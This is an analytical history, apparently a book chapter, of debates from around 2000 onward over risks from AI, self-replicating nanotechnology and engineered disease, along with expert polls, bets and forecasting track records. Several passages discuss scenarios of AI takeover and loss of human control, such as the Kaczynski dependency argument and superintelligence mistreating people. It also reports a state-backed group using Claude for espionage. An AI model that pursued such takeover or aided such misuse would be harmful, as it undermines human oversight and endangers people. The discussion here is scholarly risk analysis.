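Kurzweil said in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle, at the same table, answered that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy (2000) recalled in *Why the future doesn’t need us* that he had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil too much to dismiss the idea.

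Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage on how people might lose control without anyone taking it from them. In the passage, machines make better decisions than people, so people let machines decide more and more. Eventually society is too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. The scenario requires only that machines be useful enough for people to come to depend on them, not an intelligence explosion or a carelessly specified goal.

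Joy thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030, based on expected advances in hardware. He had expected Moore's law to run out in about 2010. In 1999 a physicist told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of a circuit, had become practical, and he concluded that computers could keep improving for another thirty years. Ordinary machines would then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a doubling every 18 months. He thought this would be enough to build the robots that Kurzweil and Moravec described, and that it was then a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

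Joy had no comparable argument about software. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. Lanier found the fragility of software reassuring, but Joy thought that people who had so much trouble making simple things work should not be designing their own replacements.

Joy grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could involve self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, something that copies itself can start small and spread widely. If it and all its copies replicated every hour, there would be almost 17 million of them after a day, given enough material and energy. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small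 groups or even individuals.

Bill Joy worried that an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory might release a genetically engineered plague. He also worried about nanotechnology, in the form of molecular machines that build things atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea, warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, which people in the field called "grey goo". Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build such machines was quite likely within 20 years, about a decade before the date he gave for an intelligent robot.

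Joy saw no adequate defence. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the planet, but Joy pointed out that it might attack the biosphere. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research on the most dangerous technologies. He hoped to build on the American decision to abandon biological weapons and on the 1972 international treaty banning them. Inspectors would check laboratories and companies, and scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take.

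The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, which weakens the precedent. Joy also admitted that his three technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because companies were developing them for ordinary customers.

### The replies to Joy

John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they accused him of tunnel vision, arguing that he could see a technology advancing quickly but not the governments, courts, protesters and customers who might slow it down.

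They used nuclear power as their main example. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of the reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) recalled a physicist who in 1940 promised every household its own supply of uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Boycotts and protests had likewise turned genetically modified food from an apparently unstoppable industry into a struggling one.

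They also argued that nothing copies itself without help from its surroundings. Thomas Malthus projected that population would grow 256-fold by 2000, but it grew only sixfold. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs, and human hosts can organise against it. Artificial replicators would be even more fragile, because early versions would work only in carefully controlled conditions. This is a good argument against accidental grey goo, but it is less reassuring about a virus designed to spread for a long time before it kills.

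Brown and Duguid were less accurate about robots. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They cited experts at a robotics conference who rated the possibility of robots displacing people at zero out of five. Their case depended heavily on machines being unable to learn, which trained neural networks have since disproved. Society has also slowed AI far less than it slowed nuclear power, as the rapid growth of AI data centres shows.

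In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thought self-replicating nanotechnology was at least one decade away and probably more than two, and that robots smarter than people would follow.

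He objected to Joy's remedy because nanotechnology was the result of many separate efforts to make things smaller, so nobody could cancel it, and a broad ban would leave the field to people who ignored bans. He preferred to give up specific things, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, had suggested making each machine get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that a stray machine couldn't reproduce.

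Kurzweil found computer viruses somewhat reassuring because he thought they did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. He conceded that they don't usually kill anyone, but argued that people would respond much more vigorously to something that did. The comparison still makes defence look too easy. A technician can wipe an infected computer and restore its files from a backup, but doctors have no equivalent for a patient, and a new vaccine takes months at best.

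The logician Selmer Bringsjord focused on robots. He accepted that the future might be dark but thought Joy's reasoning did not show that it would be, and he feared what people might do with robots more than the robots themselves. He was right that Joy's argument has a gap, because a computer a million times faster is not necessarily an intelligent robot. He also suggested that fifty years of failure cast doubt on the idea that the mind is a computer, since no machine could yet converse like a sharp toddler. This was premature, because machines could do so easily about twenty years later.

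### The argument for hurrying

Yudkowsky had been arguing about nanotechnology for more than a year before Joy's essay appeared. In a January 1999 mailing-list message, *Major Technologies*, he predicted that nanotechnology's first applications would be entirely destructive. Billy Brown (1999), another member of the list, assured him that the researchers took grey goo seriously and had thought hard about how to avoid it.

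Yudkowsky said in March that he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. His most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass people was 2020, and his most optimistic date for his own project was 2006. He put humanity's chance of survival at 30% at most. He thought that without a special effort, the war would probably come about five years before the AI, so he wanted to speed up the AI's development.

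In the same exchange, Yudkowsky called how a superintelligence would treat people a "fifty-fifty coinflip", but he still thought the superintelligence route was ten times as likely to end well as all the others combined. If AI accounts for ten-elevenths of a 30% chance of survival, the chance of surviving that way is about 27%. With even odds of good treatment, superintelligence must then have about a 55% chance of arriving in time. That is optimistic, since by his own central dates it would arrive too late.

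A list member who signed himself den Otter disagreed with Yudkowsky and considered a superintelligence far more dangerous than nanotechnology, which he described as "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people". He wanted to delay superintelligence, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become superintelligent himself, and to live on Mars in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that the Mars plan was impractical and that delay greatly increased the chance of a deadly war. He wrote that a superintelligence might turn out to be benevolent, but grey goo would certainly not spare anyone.

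The full argument needs five premises:

1. Someone will soon build self-replicating nanotechnology, and no ban can prevent this for long.
2. A war or an attack will then probably destroy humanity before anyone has a working defence.
3. With a special effort, people can build a superintelligence before that happens.
4. A superintelligence that treats people well can prevent the disaster.
5. Building it in a hurry doesn't make it much less likely to treat people well.

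In October 1999 Xiaoguang Li, another list member, summarised Yudkowsky's reasoning in a similar way, and Yudkowsky agreed with the summary. Li then asked whether creating a superintelligence would really improve the odds, since people might matter less to it than a virus particle does to a person. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know.

The conclusion depends mostly on how near the nanotechnology disaster is and on whether haste makes the AI less safe. Suppose a hurried superintelligence arrives before any disaster and has a 50% chance of treating people well. Waiting carries a probability r of disaster but allows time for research, which might raise the chance of good treatment to s. People who wait then survive with probability (1 − r) × s, and hurrying is better if this is below 50%.

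| Chance of disaster during the wait (r) | Survival if research doesn't help (s = 50%) | Survival if research helps (s = 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 28% |
| 29% | 36% | 50% |
| 5% | 48% | 67% |

If research can't raise the chance of good treatment, even a small risk from nanotechnology is a reason to hurry. If research can raise that chance to 70%, waiting is better unless the risk of disaster during the wait is above about 29%.

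In 1999 Yudkowsky was close to assuming that research couldn't help. He told Li that if benevolent superintelligences were possible, it would be because nothing stood in their way, not because people had "mounted a heroic effort". Once he changed his mind about whether a superintelligence would follow human morality, he could no longer treat extra time as worthless. The argument for speed then depended on nanotechnology posing a large and early danger.

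Bostrom made a more careful argument in 2002 about the order in which technologies arrive. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a profitable technology, but thought people might delay the dangerous ones and speed up those that offered protection. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point. If they did so before nanotechnology arrived, the superintelligence could help develop defences against nanotechnology and shorten the period in which replicators existed without those defences. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, which some people might consider a better route to superintelligence than programming one.

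Even if Bostrom was right that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, there is no reason to hurry unless nanotechnology is close. Having to face a danger eventually is also not a reason to face it early, because people could use the extra time to prepare.

People kept making the argument after its original dates had passed. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces later versions to Kurzweil and to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who proposed an "AGI Nanny" to guide humanity through the development of dangerous technologies.

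### How Bostrom, Rees and Posner ranked the dangers

Bostrom also ranked, roughly by probability, the sudden disasters that might wipe out intelligent life on Earth. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. The third was that the world is a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, an engineered disease fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. Natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom. He meant the order as a starting point for discussion.

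Fourth place understates his concern about AI, because he listed flawed superintelligence again among the disasters that leave some advanced civilisation in existence but waste most of its potential. The ranking also gives little indication of which danger was nearest. He ranked disasters by likelihood, so a likely disaster in 2090 would rank above an unlikely one in 2010.

He considered deliberate misuse of nanotechnology a far greater danger than accidents, because careful engineers could make their machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, while a terrorist would leave out that safeguard. Because of this danger, he wanted powerful states to be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused to regulate the technology.

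The evidence for engineered disease was more concrete than the evidence for nanotechnology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and then published their work. Of the top five dangers on Bostrom's list, only nuclear war and engineered disease involved technology that anyone had already demonstrated.

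In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. He was especially worried about biology, where one person's malice or mistake might kill huge numbers. He bet $1,000 that by 2020 a single biological attack or accident would have killed a million people. He treated nanomachines and superintelligent computers as more speculative and more distant.

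Richard Posner, an American federal judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to such dangers in *Catastrophe* (2004). The four he examined most closely were asteroid impacts, accidents in particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism. He also included superintelligent robots and runaway nanomachines, but gave them much less space.

Neither man produced a numbered list like Bostrom's, but both paid more attention to engineered disease than to AI. That was reasonable at the time. In 2002 American scientists had built a working polio virus from its published genetic sequence, using pieces of DNA they ordered by mail. Nobody could point to a comparable step towards superintelligence.

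### What had happened by 2026

Nobody has built a self-replicating nanoweapon, or the general-purpose molecular assembler that such a weapon would probably require. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed forecasts, points out that no transformative molecular nanotechnology appeared between 2003 and 2015. Nanotechnology in a looser sense is common. Chips have parts only a few nanometres across, and tiny fat particles carry the genetic material in some Covid-19 vaccines, but neither can copy itself.

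Molecular electronics did not replace silicon either, although computers improved nearly as fast as Joy expected. A top consumer graphics card of 2025 can perform about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second, roughly a hundred thousand times Bostrom's figure for a high-end personal computer in 2000. Joy's forecast for 2030 requires another tenfold increase.

Humanity's survival past 2015 is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's 30% estimate, because if the disaster had happened, nobody would have been around to check. The absence of assemblers is much stronger evidence. Brown and Duguid had hoped that Joy's warning would prompt people to prevent the disaster he described, but prevention can't explain why it didn't happen, since nobody came close to building an assembler.

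The case for speed fails because there was almost no risk of a nanotechnology disaster during the wait. Hurrying therefore made sense only if extra time for safety research was worth almost nothing. Advanced AI also arrived before molecular nanotechnology without anyone having to rush it to beat nanotechnology, so the technologies are coming in the order Bostrom wanted.

Yudkowsky couldn't have known this in 1999, but there were already good reasons for doubt. Joy wrote that physicists had once convinced him nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, but that he changed his mind after hearing about molecular electronics. Brown and Duguid noted that nobody had a detailed route from computer simulations to practical machines. Den Otter's complaint that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology and underestimated superintelligence has held up well.

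The ability to engineer disease, by contrast, did arrive. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. No engineered disease has yet been confirmed to have killed people on the scale that Joy and Rees feared. Covid-19 killed over a million people in 2020 alone, but Rees was right about his bet only if the virus came from a laboratory, and its origin is still disputed. The pandemic also showed the limits of the defences that Kurzweil relied on. Millions of people died even though scientists developed vaccines exceptionally fast, in under a year.

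The dangers of AI and engineered disease also now overlap, so one can't simply rank them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Later that year, researchers in California used AI to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked.

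Bostrom compared a world that gets superintelligence early with one that gets it late, but left out the weaker AI systems that come first. Those systems can help researchers develop vaccines, but they can also help an attacker make a virus before anyone has a superintelligence to stop it. This omission weakens his argument even for people who consider engineered disease the most urgent threat.

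## Expert polls, panels, bets and their track record

To rank AI against nanotechnology or disease, people needed some idea of when AI would arrive. Readers in 2000 who trusted neither Kurzweil's curves nor Lanier's complaints about software could not look up what AI researchers as a whole expected, because there seems to have been no poll of the field on this question between 1972 and 2005. People had to judge by the opinions of a few famous figures.

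### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000, soon after Joy's essay appeared, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought several of those people to Stanford University to discuss the question in the event's title, whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, who had invented genetic algorithms, a way of improving programs by random variation and selection. The panellists were Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the astronomer Frank Drake and the computer scientist John Koza.

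Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, by an audience member, describes Holland as the most doubtful. He thought intelligent machines would come eventually, but not by 2100. He said that thirty-year forecasts had always been wrong unless a strong theory supported them. His example was the board game Go, which has so many more positions than chess that faster computers would hardly help. He was right that faster searching wouldn't be enough. But within sixteen years, in 2016, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, largely because it had learned which moves were worth considering.

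None of the speakers thought intelligent machines were impossible, but their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in the field, since Hofstadter admitted that he had not invited any serious naysayers. The audience voted on nanotechnology instead. About half raised their hands when Joy asked whether nanotechnology favoured attackers, about a third thought it favoured defenders, and over two-thirds agreed with Merkle that the question needed more study.

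According to the Russian news agency РИА Новости (*Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества*, 2026), Kurzweil recalls that Stanford responded to his 1999 forecast for the Turing test by holding a conference of 1,000 people, who thought passing the test would take a hundred years rather than thirty. Slashdot's account of Hofstadter's symposium mentions no such conclusion, so he may be thinking of another event, or mainly of Holland.

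### The AI@50 poll

In July 2006 researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, which marked fifty years since the summer study that launched the field. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, quoted the original proposal's conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Someone at the meeting turned this into a poll question: "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never", so at most 18% expected it by 2056.

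This poll is weak evidence against people who expected superintelligence by 2030, because nobody recorded how many people voted, and it isn't clear who they were. According to one later description they were handpicked academic AI researchers, but Muehlhauser thinks many were probably college students. The wording also made "never" an easier answer to give, because "every aspect" of intelligence might include consciousness. Searle could have answered "never" even about a machine that outperformed people at everything.

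According to *It's a no-brainer*, Bradbury's article in The Independent, the verdict at the conference was that developers still had far to go.

### The AGI-09 survey

Three years later, a group with very different expectations met near Washington at AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build general AI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported a survey of 21 participants. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others worked for research organisations or companies. All but four were actively doing AI research.

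The survey asked when AI would reach each of four milestones: passing a Turing test, doing as well as an American third grader, producing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing people altogether. For each milestone, participants gave a best guess and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident it would be reached. When some asked which kind of Turing test was meant, the organisers told them to imagine a one-hour conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

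AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median estimates for when AI would pass the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The respondents were optimists, yet AI has progressed faster than their 50% estimate. By 2026 language models could talk sensibly for an hour on almost any subject.

Participants did much worse on how it would happen. No specific technical approach had the support of more than a few of them. The largest group favoured probability theory, and a strong majority expected designs that combined many methods. Most also thought that $100 billion a year of extra funding would speed things up by only a few years, and several thought it would slow research down, because scholars would concentrate on money and administration. They expected the breakthroughs to come from a few dedicated theorists. The breakthroughs did matter, but today's models also needed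 more computing than any small group could afford. (A typing error meant that some participants were asked about $1 billion instead, so the answers on funding are a little muddled.)

Survey participants also estimated the chance of a strongly negative outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company. Four put it above 60% in all three cases. Others were far less worried, and the answers varied so much that an average would mean little. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), concluded only that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term.

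### How the choice of respondents changes the answer

The two polls were less than three years apart, and no discovery in between explains the difference in their results. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away is unlikely to pay to attend a conference on building it. Most people at a conference on AI as a whole were working on narrower problems, and the older ones had lived through at least one AI winter.

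Polls of other groups show the same pattern. In 2007 the entrepreneur Bruce Klein asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He got 888 answers, and most respondents expected it within fifty years. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled people at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence and warned that a small, self-selected group couldn't prove anything in particular.

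| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked to date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, reported by Donald Michie | 67 British and American computer scientists | Human-level intelligence | Roughly even split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 |
| 2005, William Bainbridge | 26 technology experts | AI that can do what a human brain does | Median 2085 |
| 2006, AI@50 | Unknown number of conference participants | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never |
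| 2007, Klein | 888 people online | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | Most within 50 years |
| 2009, AGI-09 | 21 participants in a conference on general AI | Passing a Turing test | Median 2040 for a 50% chance |
| 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom | Participants in a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | Median 2050 for a 50% chance |

The table can't show how much of the variation comes from the respondents alone, because the questions differ too. A poll that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013 allows a better comparison, because they asked several groups the same questions. One question was how likely superintelligence was within thirty years of human-level AI. The results on the website of PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, show a median of 90% among people who had attended conferences on general AI and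 50% among a group drawn from the hundred most-cited AI researchers. For superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, the medians were 15% and 5%.

The most-cited researchers shouldn't be treated as the neutral group. They knew more about existing AI than the conference-goers did, but most had little reason to think about what would follow human-level AI. The conference-goers had thought about it a great deal, but they also liked the idea. These polls are best used to show how widely informed opinion varied. In the 2000s, estimates for human-level AI ranged from about 2020 to never, which was a poor basis for ruling it out by 2030 or for counting on it.

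In the oldest poll in the table, a third of respondents expected human-level AI by 1992 and were badly wrong. Those who said fifty years were predicting 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that the poll also asked about AI "taking over". About as many respondents called the risk negligible as substantial, and far fewer called it overwhelming. So a good part of the field took the danger seriously decades before the Singularity Institute existed.

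### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. They split into three groups, which covered the pace and control of AI, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

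*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group on pace and control wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to nearer problems. Horvitz and Selman traced the worry to lay people, science fiction and futurists, though the 1972 poll had also found it among computer scientists.

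This was the best evidence available in the 2000s that leading researchers rejected the danger claim, but it has two weaknesses. The panel published no vote and gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can tell whether "low likelihood" meant one in ten or one in a million. Horvitz and Selman also reported the conclusion without the arguments for it. The closest they came to giving an argument was saying that AI had made relatively graceful progress and that researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. That is a reason to doubt early dates, but it has no bearing on whether people could control a very intelligent machine.

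Horvitz's panel also included none of the main advocates of the intelligence explosion, whereas Hofstadter had invited no one who thought intelligent machines impossible. Some of Horvitz's panellists wanted more research to define the idea properly and work out how likely it was. The panel as a whole favoured research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. This was close to part of what the Singularity Institute wanted, although the panel thought the institute's reasons were far-fetched.

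The panel was much better at predicting shorter-term dangers. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI in malicious software that learned about its victims and acted on its own, and it wanted defences before any evidence of such attacks appeared. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

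Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, that the panel had seen no great urgency and had considered the outside warnings too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. They changed their minds because the timing surprised them, not because anyone had found a new argument about danger in those years.

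### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

Poll respondents lose nothing if their forecasts are wrong. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) are $20,000. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he co-founded, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

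Alan Turing had left the details of his test open, so Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published detailed rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per interview, which makes 24 hours of conversation per trial. The judges must not know the people, and everyone may invent a life story. The computer then has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
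- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The second test is stricter than it looks. A computer that was impossible to tell from a person would be as likely to come third or fourth as first or second, so it would pass only about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. Each session has at least three trials, and the rules don't make clear how many the computer has to pass. But Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he pays for it, although the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before the final one.

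Kapor thought people understand the world through their bodies, emotions and experience, much of which nobody has put into words. He could imagine a machine getting perfect marks in an exam or winning a quiz show, since these depend on remembering facts. But he doubted that a machine that hadn't lived a human life could talk convincingly about human life for hours, or match people's imagination. His argument resembles Dreyfus's argument about unconscious skill, applied to conversation.

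*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) explains that Kurzweil was relying on his forecast that engineers would copy the brain. Language models instead learned to talk about hunger and grief from what people had written, which suggests that Kapor underestimated how much of human experience people put into words.

As of December 2026, neither man has won. Kurzweil expected a long period of doubtful claims before a machine really passed, and in 2014 he rejected one himself. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman had fooled some judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Kurzweil published his own conversation with it to show how poor it was.

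More recent claims are much stronger. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two advanced language models had convinced people they were human. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. But those conversations lasted five minutes, and the bet requires two hours with each judge, which gives a machine many more chances to contradict itself or show more knowledge than a person would have.

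On the forecasting site Metaculus, 524 people answering the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Kurzweil still expects to win, and according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, he now thinks 2029 may have been a conservative prediction.

Kapor could still win the bet even if machines became far better than people at science and programming, because they might fail to pass as human. One participant in the AGI-09 survey thought Nobel-quality science might be easier for an AI than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test has to hide its superiority and imitate human weaknesses. AI companies mostly train their models to be useful and to admit to being AI, rather than to imitate weaknesses such as typing errors and boredom.

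A later bet avoids this problem. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach general intelligence by 2029. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the offer, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000 (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Musk didn't reply. Marcus had proposed five tests and would lose if AI passed any three. They included understanding a film, working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now do the last of these with research-level proofs, but the kitchen test still looks hard.

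### Do forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see?

Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He hopes the technology of those years will let him live indefinitely, and this hope may have led him to predict those dates.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this suspicion in a 1993 talk. Some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and found that each one matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

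In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007), one of the Stanford panellists, tried to repeat the exercise with forecasts of the singularity. He named the point after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, and defined it as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date. He found that half of his forecasters expected the singularity before they died, if they lived to 100.

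That is a very weak result. If a 35-year-old is assumed to live to 100, any forecast up to 65 years ahead would count as confirmation, and half of the cases still fell outside that range. Kelly also quietly dropped the most suspicious part of Maes's finding, that the dates cluster near the end of life. The people in this debate don't all fit that pattern. At 20, Yudkowsky expected AI by 2020 at the latest, decades before the end of his likely lifespan.

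Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the stronger version on a much larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range. He and Kaj Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the dated predictions. Only 12 of those 55 (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

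AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second test on an edited version of the same data. If people expect AI at the end of their lives, a 70-year-old should predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. Wishful thinking may still affect predictions of mind copying, because mind copying would save the forecaster directly and human-level AI might not. But wishful thinking is a poor reason to dismiss forecasts of human-level AI in general. Even Kurzweil bases his dates on curves that can be checked independently of his age.

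### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Armstrong and Sotala, by contrast, found that about a third of the forecasts they labelled expert, 21 of 62, put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to check soon. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better at predicting AI than anyone else.

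That last conclusion, which people often cite, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on another kind of reasoning. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the type of person who made them.

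| Forecaster | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

This table is based on small numbers, but its results are consistent with the polls. People building general AI give answers similar to those of futurists, other AI researchers are more cautious, and everyone else is more cautious still. The correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts give the same answers, but it doesn't show that the experts' answers are accurate.

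Armstrong and Sotala gave better reasons to doubt these forecasts. They drew on psychological research showing that experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 2030 does it once and waits decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by hard work, which is fairly predictable, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve since the nineteenth century. They thought its age hinted that a solution was probably not close. The arrival of human-level AI was even harder to predict, because nobody knew which ideas were missing, whereas the hypothesis was at least clearly stated.

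Grading a forecaster's record doesn't settle much either, since somebody has to decide what counts as a success. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil graded 108 of his own predictions for 2009 and found 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" and only one simply wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that the prediction would come true within a few more years. That standard is fair for most purposes, but far too generous in a debate about how much time is left.

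### What a missed date proves

Superintelligence did not arrive by 2010, Yudkowsky's target, or by 2020, the end of the Singularity Institute's range. Yudkowsky had disowned his early writings long before then, but others have used such failures to argue that there was never anything to worry about.

A missed date counts against the method that produced it, but it doesn't necessarily make AI less likely in the years that follow. Suppose that in 2000 somebody thought two views equally plausible. On the fast view, there was a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2010 and a 40% chance between 2010 and 2040. On the slow view, the chances were zero and 5%. That person would have put the chance of superintelligence between 2010 and 2040 at 22.5%, the average of 40% and 5%.

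When 2010 passes without it, trust in the fast view should fall from a half to a third, because this result was certain under the slow view and had only even odds under the fast one. But the fast view now implies an 80% chance by 2040, since the half of its probability that fell before 2010 has been ruled out. With the slow view's chance at 5%, the new estimate is ⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 5%, or 30%. The danger in the next thirty years has therefore become more likely, even though the enthusiasts have lost credibility. The estimate would fall instead if the slow view had been more plausible to start with, or if the fast view had put nearly all its probability before 2010.

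The claim that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't depend on when it arrives. Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, but still thought the subject deserved serious research.

Missed dates do weaken some versions of the danger claim. One is that a small team could build a seed AI in secret. Small teams failed to do so for a quarter of a century, and then huge companies made visible progress, which is evidence against that version. Anyone who believed in the danger only because they trusted Yudkowsky or Kurzweil also had good reason to believe in it less when his predicted dates proved wrong.

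### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Polls are now much larger. AI Impacts keeps a table of them that includes three surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences.

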